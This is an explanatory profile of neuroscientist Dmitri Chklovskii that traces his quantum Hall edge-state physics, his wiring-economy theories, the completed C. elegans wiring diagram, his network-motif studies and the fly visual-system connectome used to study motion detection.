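# Dmitri "Mitya" Chklovskii: from theoretical physics to computational neuroscience

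## Who is Dmitri Chklovskii, and how did a physicist come to study the brain?

Dmitri Chklovskii (pronounced "Shklovskii"), whom colleagues call Mitya, is a theoretical neuroscientist who trained in theoretical physics. He leads the Neural Circuits and Algorithms group at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Neuroscience in New York. Neuroscientists know him best for maps of nervous systems. His group filled the gaps in the wiring diagram of a tiny worm, and he later started and led a project that assembled the largest such map of its time, according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Dmitri "Mitya" Chklovskii, Ph.D.* Much of his other work is theoretical, at first on why brains are laid out as they are and more recently on what a single nerve cell computes.

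A neuron, or nerve cell, receives inputs through branches called dendrites and sends its output along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the contact through which one neuron signals to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each making synapses with some 10⁴ others, according to Janelia's *Chklovskii Lab* page. Identifying a synapse requires images that resolve a few nanometres. Many synapses sit on small bumps on the dendrites. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Highlights of the Year* (2000), a trillion of these bumps would fit into a thimble.

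Chklovskii's undergraduate studies were half physics and half engineering. He earned a doctorate in physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 with a thesis titled *Transport properties of the quantum Hall state*, supervised by the physicist Patrick A. Lee. He continued in physics at Harvard as a Junior Fellow of the Society of Fellows, then moved into neuroscience as a Sloan Fellow at the Salk Institute in California. In 1999 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island, hired him as an assistant professor to start computational neuroscience there. The laboratory's *Highlights of the Year* (1999) named him as the first recruit to a building that the laboratory was just finishing for the purpose. He rose to associate professor. In July 2007 he opened a lab at Janelia Farm, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus in Virginia, and ran it until July 2014, when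 he moved to the Simons Foundation, the Flatiron Institute's parent.

### Electrons at the edge of a sheet

Chklovskii first worked in physics, on the quantum Hall effect, and some physicists still attach his name to that work. Where two suitable semiconductors meet, electrons can collect in a layer so thin that they move in only two dimensions. Experimenters cool this layer to near absolute zero and apply a strong magnetic field at right angles to it. When they drive a current along the layer, a voltage appears across it. As the field increases, the ratio of that voltage to the current, called the Hall resistance, rises in steps with flat plateaus between them, rather than smoothly as one would expect.

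The steps arise because the magnetic field limits electrons in the sheet to evenly spaced energies called Landau levels, E = (n + ½)ħω, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ω is proportional to the field. Each level has room for one electron per quantum of magnetic flux through the sheet (leaving aside the electron's spin). The ratio of electrons to flux quanta, called the filling factor, is therefore the number of full levels. Where it is a whole number, the next free place is a full energy gap higher, so the electrons cannot rearrange themselves. Such a region is called incompressible and behaves like an insulator. Where the top level is only partly full, electrons can move and even out the electric potential. That region is compressible and behaves much like a metal.

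In one of the two standard pictures of the effect, the current runs along the edges of the sheet. The force that confines the electrons also raises the energy of the Landau levels near the edge, and a one-dimensional channel forms wherever a level crosses the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. The number of channels gives the height of the plateau. But this picture leaves out the repulsion between electrons. Taken literally, it implies that the density of electrons falls at the edge in abrupt steps, which their repulsion would make very unstable. Several of the subtler experiments did not fit the picture either.

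Chklovskii, Shklovskii and Glazman (1992), in *Electrostatics of edge channels*, included the repulsion between electrons from the start. Chklovskii was still a doctoral student, and his co-authors were the theoretical physicists Boris Shklovskii and Leonid Glazman. Their calculation begins without a magnetic field. A metal gate with a negative voltage pushes electrons away, leaving an empty strip beside it. Beyond the strip, the electron density rises smoothly as n₀√((x − L)/(x + L)), where n₀ is the density deep inside the electron sheet, the sheet begins at x = L, and L is proportional to the gate voltage.

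Now add the field. It barely changes this profile, since moving charge about costs a lot of electrostatic energy. But going inwards from the edge, the local filling factor has to pass through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and around each whole number the electrons lock into a narrow strip of constant density. The edge thus divides into alternating strips, wide compressible ones and thin incompressible ones. The width w of an incompressible strip follows from

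w² = 2εΔE / (π²e²g)

where ΔE is the energy gap between levels, g the slope of the density at that spot, e the electron's charge and ε the semiconductor's dielectric constant. The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. Where the density would otherwise slope, a flat strip has slightly too many electrons on its outer side and too few on its inner side, and this sets up a step in the electric potential. The strip can widen until the step matches the gap. A steep edge therefore has thinner strips than a gentle one.

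So physicists could now treat the edge channels as strips with a calculable width rather than as lines. Chklovskii and colleagues also found a fixed relation between the widths of neighbouring strips that doesn't depend on the field, the gate voltage or the number of the strip. They used the theory to explain measurements of how electrons in different edge channels come into balance.

Physicists widely adopted the theory. Two decades later Salman, Yucel and Siddiki (2012), in *Edge electrostatics revisited*, called it pioneering and wrote of "Chklovskii edge-states". They also criticized the 1992 model for treating compressible strips as perfect metals and incompressible ones as perfect insulators, which they thought nobody could justify for a real device, and for putting the gate, the electrons and the atoms that supply them on one plane. The model usually makes the incompressible strips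 too wide. When Salman and colleagues solved the electrostatics in three dimensions, strips thinner than the relevant quantum length scales vanished. They concluded that in samples of typical shape, incompressible strips with different filling factors could not exist side by side. This is a serious correction, because the original model shows a whole series of strips. The basic idea was also not wholly new in 1992, since Albert Chang and Rolf Gerhardts, among others, had already discussed the effects of repulsion at the edge. The 1992 paper contributed a set of formulas simple enough for others to use and criticize.

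Chklovskii worked on the subject for several years. Chklovskii, Matveev and Shklovskii (1993), in *Ballistic conductance of interacting electrons in the quantum Hall regime*, extended the theory of these strips to a narrow channel with two edges, where the density has the shape of a dome. If the strip in the middle of the channel is incompressible, the conductance sits on a plateau. The middle strip is compressible over most of the range of magnetic fields, so the theory also covers the rises between plateaus. Chklovskii also studied disorder with his supervisor. Chklovskii and Lee (1993), in *Transport properties between quantum Hall plateaus*, reduced its effect on the conductivity peaks to a single number, which depends on how steeply the electron density typically varies from place to place.

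In 1995, by then at Harvard, Chklovskii published a solo paper, *The Structure of Fractional Edge States*, about what happens inside one of the ribbons. He used a mathematical device called the composite fermion, an electron with two quanta of magnetic flux attached, which let him treat strongly interacting electrons as weakly interacting particles. These particles feel an effective magnetic field proportional to the difference between the filling factor and one half. At an edge where the filling factor falls from one to zero, the effective field therefore passes through zero and changes sign.

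An edge of width a holds roughly √(a/ℓ) channels, where ℓ is the magnetic length, the natural unit of size for an electron orbit in the field, so an edge four times as wide has twice as many channels. Particles move in wide circles near the line where the effective field is zero, and in tighter ones farther out. At a distance x from the line, the radius is about ℓa/x. The relevant orbit has a radius about equal to its distance from the line, which makes the radius √(ℓa). The number of flux quanta inside that orbit gives the number of channels.

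In his numerical results, a perfectly sharp edge has one channel, and more appear in pairs as the edge becomes smoother. An edge six magnetic lengths wide has one additional pair, and an edge twelve magnetic lengths wide has more, with incompressible strips of fractional filling between the channels. The same calculation partly settled a dispute over two seemingly incompatible models of the edge of a sheet with filling factor 2/3. Chklovskii found that one model describes sharp edges and the other smooth ones, with the change at about three magnetic lengths. He pointed out that his method breaks down for very smooth edges.

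### Leaving physics

Physics departments offered Chklovskii faculty jobs, but he turned them down. He gave several reasons in a podcast interview, published as a transcript in *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act as their own optimal feedback controllers* (Middlebrooks, 2025). He had enjoyed the freedom of his first postdoctoral post, and a second one in another subject would let him keep doing research without constraints. He had also long felt torn between the rigour of theoretical physics and a wish to solve practical problems. He looked at many fields and chose neuroscience because "how does the brain work" seemed to him a big enough question.

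Middlebrooks objected that physics has big questions too, such as how the universe works. Chklovskii agreed, but said that physicists are limited by the experiments they can do, and that this has not changed much since he left, whereas in neuroscience it has changed enormously. He remembered wondering over beer as a postdoc what one might learn by recording from ten neurons at once. The feeling then was that such recordings would make it possible to really understand how the brain works. Nowadays, he thinks, experimenters can do more or less any experiment they like, and the hard part is knowing which to do. Chklovskii was describing his choice thirty years later and says he never regretted it, so he has probably tidied the story somewhat. His memory of the ten neurons also weakens the account's optimism, because neuroscientists passed that number long ago without gaining the understanding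 they had hoped for.

At the Salk Institute, Chklovskii joined the laboratory of Charles Stevens, who pioneered many techniques for studying how messages cross synapses, according to the institute's president (Salk Institute, 2022). Chklovskii was a theorist, but he learned neuroscience among experimentalists. This left him with a liking for thinking about the brain at the level of the physiology of neurons, largely, he told Middlebrooks, because there is so much data about it.

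It also bears on his views about what physicists are good for in biology, a touchy matter among biologists. Middlebrooks recalled a molecular biologist opening a conference by saying that the field should give up and let the physicists in, and how much that had annoyed him. Chklovskii's first answer was a joke at his own side's expense: physicists think they can solve any problem, and "they're very arrogant, but they're right." What they can really do, he went on, is enter an unfamiliar field and pick out a question whose answer would count as understanding. (He guessed that about half of the computational neuroscientists he most admires began in physics, and admitted that he had not done the statistics.)

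In his view, theoretical physicists have a gap too, because they lack an engineer's training. They learn how nature works but not how to build things that work. This may not matter for most of physics, but he thinks it matters for the brain, because evolution built brains to keep solving practical problems in often hostile surroundings. To support this, he cited Richard Feynman's remark that one does not understand what one cannot build. Computer scientists have the opposite gap, since they know how to build but know less about how living things work.

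Chklovskii strongly disapproves of physicists who ask biologists which problem needs solving. He said physicists should first understand the biology "as well as biologists do, or better," and only then formulate the problem. Few people could meet that standard in physics, engineering and biology together, and he does not ask it of everyone. He said biologists are doing fine as they are, and that combining all three kinds of training is for those who want to understand the brain well enough to build an artificial one.

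His own first problem in neuroscience was much more modest. Nobody had equations for how a brain thinks, but evolution fascinated him, and he thought simpler equations might explain how a brain is built. He told Middlebrooks that this only scratched the surface of the brain's function. He settled on wiring, the idea that evolution arranged neurons to keep the wiring between them short. His work on it shows habits from his quantum Hall years. Chklovskii and Koulakov (1999) filed *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex* under soft condensed matter physics. They asked which arrangement of the patches of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other would need the least wire, much as a physicist asks which arrangement of charges has the least energy.

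## Does saving wire explain how a brain is laid out?

The explanation for the eye patches applies a broader hypothesis, called wiring optimization or wiring economy, that evolution limited the resources needed to connect neurons. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed it more than a century ago. The wiring is extensive even in a cubic millimetre of cortex, which contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and four kilometres of axon.

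The brain's wiring takes up room, and a larger brain can make birth harder. Wiring also uses energy, and signals take time to travel along it. In his interview with Middlebrooks, Chklovskii compared the problem of saving wire to arranging transistors on a semiconductor chip. In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) applied the argument to the visual cortex more widely. They argued that its many maps reflect which neurons connect to which, because connecting distant neurons takes more resources.

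Minimizing wire with no other requirement would leave a brain with no wire at all, which could do nothing, so the hypothesis needs a constraint. Chklovskii usually took the connections as given and asked what wire thickness or arrangement of neurons would serve them best.

### How much of the cortex should be wire?

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, asked what share of grey matter should be wire, by which they meant axons and dendrites. The rest is mostly the swellings and bumps where synapses sit, supporting cells called glia, and fluid.

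Imagine widening every axon in a block of cortex. Signals travel faster in a wider axon, because their speed grows as the square root of its diameter. But wider axons also swell the block, which pushes everything apart and gives the signals farther to go. Suppose wire fills a fraction φ of the block and every axon becomes 1% wider. The signals speed up by half a per cent, while distances grow by 2φ/(3 − φ) per cent. The gain and the loss cancel when

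2φ/(3 − φ) = 1/2

which gives φ = 3/5. Below that fraction, thicker axons shorten the delays, and above it they lengthen them. The same sum works for dendrites, where a signal fades with distance and a wider branch carries it farther, again as the square root of the diameter.

Chklovskii and Stevens, in *Wiring optimization in the brain*, had already reached the same fraction by asking how many synapses each neuron could have. They required travel times to stay the same as the cortex grew. An axon twice as long must then conduct twice as fast, so it has to be four times as wide and takes up 32 times the volume. Adding synapses adds wire, which enlarges the cortex, so the wire must be longer and thicker still. They called this runaway growth a "wiring catastrophe". In their formula, the number of synapses per neuron is proportional to φ(1 − φ)^(2/3), which peaks when φ is three fifths.

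Chklovskii and his co-authors measured the real fraction by classifying 4,837 outlines of cell parts in electron micrographs of mouse brain. Wire filled 59% of the tissue in visual cortex, 62% in olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus. The average was 58.5%, give or take 4.3 percentage points, which is not significantly different from 60%.

This is a striking match for a theory with no adjustable number in it. But Chklovskii and Stevens quoted an earlier measurement of 60% in their opening lines, so it wasn't really a forecast. The peak is also rather flat. By their formula, a cortex that was half wire would have only about 3% fewer synapses, so it is hard to see why evolution would have reached the optimum so exactly. Chklovskii and Stevens counted the flatness as an advantage, because small local errors do little harm. The samples also left out cell bodies and blood vessels. With those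 included, the wire fraction could be anywhere from 50% to 66%, depending on whether cell bodies count as wire.

Chklovskii and colleagues warned that evolution might have optimized something else and produced the three-fifths figure as a by-product. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* (2015) explored one alternative, an economy of spines, the bumps on dendrites that receive synapses. It also divided the cortex into five components, while the 2002 paper divided it only into wire and everything else.

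Many neuroscientists think that long-term memories involve new synapses. If the 2002 argument is right, the cortex already has as many synapses as it can fit, so it would have to remove some to make room for new ones, or else work less well.

### Where should each neuron go?

The three-fifths rule is about amounts and doesn't determine where anything should go. Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, had worked on that problem before Chklovskii. One of his test cases was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm about a millimetre long. Many of its neurons sit in clusters called ganglia. Eleven ganglia can be arranged from head to tail in about 40 million orders. Cherniak checked every order and reported in 1994 that the real one needs the least wire. This method becomes impractical for more than a dozen or so components.

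Chklovskii wanted to place individual neurons. For that he used a method from computer engineering that replaces the search with an equation. Let xᵢ be the position of neuron i along the body, and Aᵢⱼ the strength of the connection between neurons i and j. Let fₖ be the position of a sense organ or muscle, and Bᵢₖ the strength of neuron i's connection to it. The best layout is the set of positions xᵢ that minimizes

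½ Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + Σ Bᵢₖ(xᵢ − fₖ)²

The half is there because the first sum counts each pair of neurons twice. The sense organs and muscles stay fixed; otherwise, the optimal layout would put every neuron on the same spot. The problem is mathematically the same as finding where the knots come to rest in a web of rubber bands with some ends pinned down. Each neuron ends up at the weighted average position of everything it connects to.

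A neuron at position x might have a connection of weight 2 to a fixed point at 0 and a connection of weight 1 to a fixed point at 1. If wiring cost grows with the square of distance, the total is 2x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If it grows in proportion to distance, the total between the two points is 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, which is lowest at x = 0. The same wiring diagram can therefore lead to two different predicted layouts, depending on the assumed wiring cost, which nobody knows exactly.

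### An unfinished map

At Cold Spring Harbor a biologist told Chklovskii that all this was just theory, and asked why he didn't test it. Chklovskii replied that nobody had a full wiring diagram for any circuit. The colleague said that there was one, for *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, which a group in Cambridge had published in 1986. (Chklovskii doesn't name the colleague in the interview, but his paper on the test thanks Michael Hengartner for pointing out the worm's attractions.)

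Chklovskii asked his student Beth Chen to compute the best layout from the diagram. In her model, most of the neurons collapsed towards the head and the others towards the tail. She investigated and found a gap in the middle of the diagram. The Cambridge group had traced the crowded circuits at the two ends of the worm by hand, but had not finished the more repetitive stretch between them. According to Chklovskii, most worm biologists hadn't noticed the gap.

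According to Chen's doctoral thesis, *Neuronal Network of C. elegans* (2007), 58 of the 75 motor neurons in the mid-section had no published reconstruction. More than a fifth of the recorded synapses also didn't match between the two neurons' entries. For instance, one neuron's entry might show a synapse onto a second neuron, while the second neuron's entry didn't record it.

Chen spent over a year on the repair, much of it at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, where David Hall's laboratory kept the Cambridge group's micrographs and notebooks. The notebooks contained full tracings of 24 of the missing neurons and partial ones of many others. The Cambridge group had never photographed one stretch along the worm's back at high magnification, so Chen and Hall took new images of the original slices of worm. The slices were so old and brittle that they deteriorated under the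 microscope, and the new images covered only about nine thousandths of a millimetre.

Chklovskii remembers the Cambridge group as having done 90% of the work, but by Chen's count 24% of the connections in her diagram were new or corrected. She put the diagram at 97% complete, with 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 electrical junctions between neurons and 1,410 contacts with muscles. It was still a composite of several animals, and it had gaps for 39 neurons on the back of the worm. Varshney, Chen and colleagues later published the network with a statistical analysis in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

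### How well the worm fits

Chen, Hall and Chklovskii published the placement test in 2006, and Chen's thesis reprints it. They covered 279 of the worm's neurons, leaving out those in the pharynx (the feeding organ) and a few without connections. Because the worm is so thin, they treated it as a line.

On average, the model placed a neuron 9.7% of the body length away from its real position, and half of the neurons were within 5.1%. Random placement gave an average error of 34.6%. Chen and her co-authors also tested a rival explanation, that neurons sit close together when they descend from the same cells in the embryo, and its error was 26.1%. Wiring is a much better guide to a neuron's position than ancestry, but the model did badly in the tail, where it scattered neurons that sit together in ganglia.

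The worm's real layout is also not optimal. On the model's measure of wiring, it scores about four times as high as the best layout, and a random layout scores about four times as high again. The excess comes from connections between neurons. Connections to sense organs and muscles score slightly lower in the real worm than in the model's best layout.

Chen and her co-authors tried powers of distance from 1 to 4, and squared distance was about the best at predicting neurons' positions. Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, instead found that the real wiring came closest to the optimum when they used plain distance. They worked in two dimensions, fixed the sensory and motor neurons, and moved only the interneurons, which connect other neurons. But squaring exaggerates any excess, so their comparison is probably biased towards plain distance.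 Comparing position errors is a fairer test, although it can't establish that the burden of wire on the worm actually grows with the square of distance.

Nearly all the neurons that the model misplaced most had fibres running along more than a quarter of the worm's body, and many had special roles. All the known pioneers of the worm's main nerve cord were among them. Pioneers grow first and lay a path for later fibres. One of them, AVG, sends the first fibre backwards from the head, and its cell body stays there although most of its synapses are elsewhere. Other outliers were command interneurons, which drive the worm forwards or backwards, and their cell bodies sit close to where their inputs arrive.

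Chen and her co-authors then built a second model, in which all of a neuron's synapses share one wire. Its average error was 9.45% with special rules for pioneers and command neurons, and 10.7% without them. The gain is small, and they had taken the rules from the same worm they were trying to explain. The outliers are more useful for making predictions. Two other neurons, DVC and PVR, showed the same pattern as the pioneers, so Chen and her colleagues proposed that these neurons might also guide growth.

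### The trouble with long connections

A few months later, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, argued against the idea that nervous systems have optimal layouts. They used a computer to search for layouts with less wire by repeatedly swapping the positions of neurons while keeping every connection. In a worm network of 277 neurons, they could save 48% of the wire. Among 95 areas of macaque cortex, they could save 32%, or 12.5% if only areas of similar size changed places. They thought earlier studies had found perfect layouts partly because those studies had so few pieces to move, such as Cherniak's eleven ganglia.

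The savings came from shortening long connections. To find out what long connections do, Kaiser and Hilgetag left the neurons in place and rewired them with the shortest connections possible. This cut the wire by up to 90%, but signals then had to pass through more neurons to get from one part of the network to another, which adds delay and noise. They concluded that nervous systems balance wiring against other needs, including short processing paths.

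The worm data in this study came largely from the 1986 diagram, which had gaps. Those gaps are unlikely to explain the conflict with the strict hypothesis, because Chen's completed diagram led to much the same result. Chen and her co-authors found a squared wiring cost four times the minimum, as it would be if every wire were twice as long as necessary. A saving of 48% also means that the wires are nearly twice as long as necessary. The methods differ, so the agreement is only rough, but neither group found that the worm's layout was optimal. Chen and her co-authors made the weaker claim that wiring cost largely predicts where neurons sit.

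Kaiser and Hilgetag's explanation is also incomplete, because swapping neurons' positions leaves all the connections intact, so a signal in the rearranged worm takes exactly as many steps as in the real one. Short paths may explain why the worm has long-range connections, but not why the neurons they join don't sit closer together. Randomly connected networks also came very close to the shortest possible paths in their comparison, so short paths are weak evidence that evolution selected for them. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2010) likewise proposed a trade-off between saving wire and communicating efficiently, but it too was about which neurons connect rather than where they sit.

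Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007), in *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, replied more directly by suggesting that a network can be wasteful as a whole and still contain a part that is close to optimal. The wires that connect sensory and motor neurons to sense organs and muscles make up only 15% of the worm's connections, but they are close to optimal and are enough to predict the main features of how neurons group into ganglia and gather in the head. This fits Chen's finding that the real worm uses little wire for exactly these connections. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja also extracted a near-optimal subnetwork with 84% of the neurons and a position error of only 5.4%, but a method that sets aside the parts that fit badly is bound to improve the fit. The 15% result is stronger because anatomy determines which wires it includes.

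### Neurons take up space

The rubber-band model can also put several neurons at the same point, although real neurons can't overlap. This causes limited error in a worm with 302 neurons, but in larger brains, with many more connections per neuron, the model gives impossible layouts.

In 2011 Marta Rivera-Alba, Chklovskii and others added the missing constraint, the space each neuron needs, and tested it on the lamina cartridge, a small repeating module in the fruit fly's visual system. They used partly automated electron-microscope reconstruction to get the shapes of its neurons and the positions of their synapses. In their model, the need for space pushes neurons apart while short wiring pulls them together. Together, these two effects could explain the module's structure. The cartridge is only one small circuit, but the study extended the work on placing individual neurons beyond the worm.

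De Polavieja joined Chklovskii on a follow-up. In *Wiring economy can account for cell body placement across species*, Rivera-Alba, Peng and colleagues (2014) asked why cell bodies lie among the wiring in mammalian cortex but apart from it in invertebrates. They suggested that both arrangements come from the same pressure to keep the wired tissue small, since anything embedded in it lengthens the surrounding wires.

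## What did his wiring diagrams reveal, and what did they leave unexplained?

In the placement studies, Chklovskii took a circuit's connections as given and asked where its neurons should be. He also wanted to know whether the connections themselves could help explain how a circuit works. In the early 2000s nobody could trace a full wiring diagram of even a small piece of cortex, so he and his colleagues began with samples and asked how much the wiring differed from random connections.

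### Rat cortex, four neurons at a time

*Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits* (Song, Sjöström and colleagues, 2005) is based on recordings first made to study how synapses change. The experimenters cut slices of visual cortex from rats 12 to 20 days old and attached fine glass pipettes to as many as four large neurons at once, all of one type from layer 5. They made each neuron fire in turn and looked for a small rise in voltage in the others. In 816 attempts they tested 8,050 possible connections and found 931, or 11.6%.

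If each connection formed independently with that probability p, then among N pairs of neurons about Np² should have connections in both directions. For the 4,025 pairs in the data this gives 54, but there were 218, four times as many. Others had already reported an excess of two-way connections, but Song and colleagues also examined groups of three. They compared the real trios with random ones that had the same proportions of one-way and two-way pairs, so the excess in pairs couldn't by itself produce an excess in trios. Several patterns were still more common in the real trios than in the random ones. Small patterns that occur more often than chance predicts are called network motifs. Roughly, if A connects with B and B with C, in whatever direction, then A and C connect several times more often than chance predicts.

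The connections varied widely in strength. The average connection raised the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.77 millivolts, but the strongest 17% of connections accounted for about half of the total strength. The distribution was close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the strengths roughly formed a bell curve. Song and colleagues suggested that this could happen if each episode of learning multiplied a connection's strength by a random factor. After many episodes, the logarithm of the strength would be a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

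Strong connections also clustered more than weak ones, and the paper describes the network as "a skeleton of stronger connections in a sea of weaker ones." By its estimate, a neuron of this type receives input from about 44 similar neurons in a patch of cortex 0.3 millimetres across. Only two or three of those inputs are stronger than 2 millivolts, but they may be enough to make the neuron fire if they all arrive together.

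The two-way connections were a puzzle for theories of learning. These synapses follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse's strength changes depending on which of its two neurons fires first and how long before the other. If A fires just before B, the synapse from A to B gets stronger and the one from B to A gets weaker. In simulations, the simplest version of this rule makes two-way connections rarer than chance. Song and colleagues pointed out that the rule becomes symmetric when neurons fire faster than 50 times a second, but left open whether that was enough to explain the excess of two-way connections.

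They also found that neither the distance between neurons, their depth in the slice nor the age of the rats explained the result, but they conceded that hidden subtypes of neuron might. Later evidence on two-way connections is mixed. *Slicing, sampling, and distance-dependent effects affect network measures in simulated cortical circuit* reports that Holmgren, Ko and their colleagues also found an excess, while Lefort and colleagues found none. So the fourfold figure may not hold for cortex in general.

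### The same patterns in a worm

Chklovskii told Middlebrooks that the worm *C. elegans* was "where we first discovered motifs in neuroscience." This is fair if "we" includes many other researchers. In *Network motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues found motifs in the worm's wiring and in networks from biochemistry, ecology and engineering. Chklovskii was the fifth of six authors, and the last was Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute. Some of the patterns were already known. Varshney and colleagues credit the Cambridge group's 1986 paper with noticing the triangles, and Richard Durbin's 1987 thesis with noticing the two-way connections. The 2002 paper added a general definition of motifs and a statistical test.

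In *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain* (2004), Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii looked for larger patterns. They found that some patterns of two, three and four neurons were more common than expected from the frequency of the smaller patterns inside them, but no pattern of five was. They proposed these more common patterns as candidates for modules that each perform a standard computation.

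All of this work used the unfinished diagram. After Chen repaired it, Varshney and colleagues could run the statistics on a nearly complete network. They estimated that it was about 90% complete, a more cautious figure than the 97% in Chen's thesis, because they thought many gap junctions (electrical contacts between neurons) were invisible in the old micrographs.

Two-way connections and triangles were still more common than expected by chance, much as in rat cortex, and the number of synapses per connection was similarly skewed. The network was also a "small world", in which neurons cluster tightly but a signal can reach any neuron in a few steps. With both chemical synapses and gap junctions counted, the average path between two neurons was 2.87 connections, compared with 2.62 in a random network whose neurons had the same numbers of partners, and the clustering was about two and a half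 times as high. The neurons with the most partners were a pair called AVA, which control backward movement.

The function of the motifs is less clear. Neurons have to touch to connect, and if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C probably lie close together too, so triangles could be a by-product of proximity. Varshney and colleagues rejected this explanation for lack of evidence and said they believed the motifs have a function. A worm neuron connects with only about 15% of the neurons it touches, so contact isn't enough for a connection. But proximity could still contribute to the triangles, and their random networks didn't rule this out because they could join neurons that never touch. The similarity between the worm and rat motifs is suggestive, but it is not yet evidence of a shared computation.

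They also tried to get from structure to activity. Current flows through a gap junction from the higher voltage to the lower, so if Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i and Aᵢⱼ the number of junctions between neurons i and j, then

τ dVᵢ/dt = Σ Aᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

where τ is a time constant of roughly 10 milliseconds. The solutions are sums of modes, patterns of voltage that keep their shape as they fade. A slow mode usually points to two groups of neurons with strong links inside each group and weak links between them, which makes it a reasonable place to look for a working circuit. One mode largely matched a circuit that biologists had already linked to social behaviour and the sensing of oxygen. The slowest took about 83 milliseconds to fade, or 16 if the model allowed for current leaking out of the cells.

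The same approach was much less reliable for chemical synapses, because an electron micrograph of the worm doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Varshney and colleagues guessed, treating 26 neurons that use the transmitter GABA as inhibitory and all the others as excitatory. They found that, in the worst case, small errors in the diagram would scramble most of the modes of the combined network. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (2026), Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues repeated the motif search with newer data on which connections excite and which inhibit.

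### Slicing a fly's brain

At Janelia, Chklovskii had the means to make new maps. His lab's page, *Chklovskii Lab*, describes a plan to match the parts of a circuit with the mathematical steps of an algorithm, starting with the circuits a fly uses to see. The main obstacle was labour, because the images ran to trillions of pixels and nobody could trace neurons through them by hand as the Cambridge group had done.

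His collaborators included Shin-ya Takemura, who led the reconstruction; Ian Meinertzhagen of Dalhousie University, an expert on the anatomy of the fly's visual system; and the geneticist Gerald Rubin. Another, Louis Scheffer, came from chip design. According to IEEE CEDA's *Louis Scheffer*, he was planning a 2004 Paris conference on the wiring inside computers when a colleague told him about Chklovskii, who studied the wiring inside brains. Scheffer invited Chklovskii to speak there and at two more conferences. Chklovskii then invited him to speak at Janelia, where Scheffer ended up working.

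They chose the medulla, the second relay station behind the fly's eye. Medical Xpress' *Researchers map complex motion-detection circuitry in flies* (2013) describes the procedure. The team froze a fly's brain, cut it into very thin slices and photographed the medulla in 1,460 of them with an electron microscope. They aligned more than 10,000 images into a single stack. A program then followed each neuron from slice to slice, and people corrected the places where it had joined two neurons into one or split one into two. The team identified synapses by structures visible at the contact, and each neuron's type by comparing its shape with those known from other methods.

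Proofreading was the slow step. Scheffer told IEEE CEDA that tracing one image from scratch took at least ten hours, while checking the computer's version took about one. He put the whole medulla at 153,000 images. At an hour each, checking them all would take one person about 75 working years.

The team published the map, with 379 neurons and 8,637 synaptic contacts, in *Nature* in August 2013. The Simons Foundation's profile of Chklovskii calls it the largest connectome of its time, but that depends on what one counts. In the same issue, Moritz Helmstaedter and colleagues described a piece of mouse retina with 950 neurons. Their stain showed the outlines of cells but not the synapses, so they had to infer connections from where cells touched. The fly map had more synapses that had been directly seen. It also had more than the 6,393 chemical synapses between neurons in the worm's diagram,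 although that diagram covers nearly a whole nervous system and the fly map only a small part of one.

### How a fly might see motion

The map bore on the old problem of how neural circuits detect the direction of motion. A single light-sensitive cell can't do this alone, so a circuit has to compare signals from at least two points in the scene. In the Hassenstein-Reichardt model of 1956, the circuit delays the signal from the point that an object passes first when it moves in the direction the circuit detects. The two signals then arrive together and reinforce each other, but only for motion in that direction. In the Barlow-Levick model of 1965, the circuit instead delays an inhibitory signal from the point that the object passes second. An object moving the opposite way reaches that point first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the response.

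When the fly project began, Chklovskii told Medical Xpress, "we did not even know which cells output motion signal." The team suspected a type called T4, because its four varieties send their axons to four different layers, one for each direction of motion. Recordings by another group soon confirmed that T4 cells respond to direction. The team then traced T4's inputs and found that most came from two types of neuron, Mi1 and Tm3, which both carry signals from the same cells nearer the eye.

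Each T4 cell received input from a group of Mi1 cells and a group of Tm3 cells. The team traced both groups back towards the eye and found that the areas of the scene they covered had slightly different centres. In about 70% of cases, the shift between the centres lined up with the T4 cell's preferred direction of motion. Chklovskii proposed that an object moving in that direction would activate the Tm3 cells before the Mi1 cells, and other laboratories began looking for a delay between the two.

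They found that Mi1 responds about 15 milliseconds later than Tm3, which is probably too short a delay for a cell that responds best to patterns repeating about once a second. The order of the signals was also a problem. If the slower signal comes from the point that the object passes second, the two signals arrive even further apart, so the arrangement works only as a veto, with Mi1 inhibiting T4. But the evidence on Mi1's transmitter suggests that it excites T4.

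The team therefore mapped the circuit again, with Chklovskii, by then in New York, as a co-author. In *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (2017), Takemura, Nern and colleagues shaved the tissue away with a beam of ions and photographed each new surface, which gave a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. The first study had densely sampled only one column of the medulla, which handles one point of the scene. The new block covered seven columns and contained more than 900 neurons, including over 60 T4 cells.

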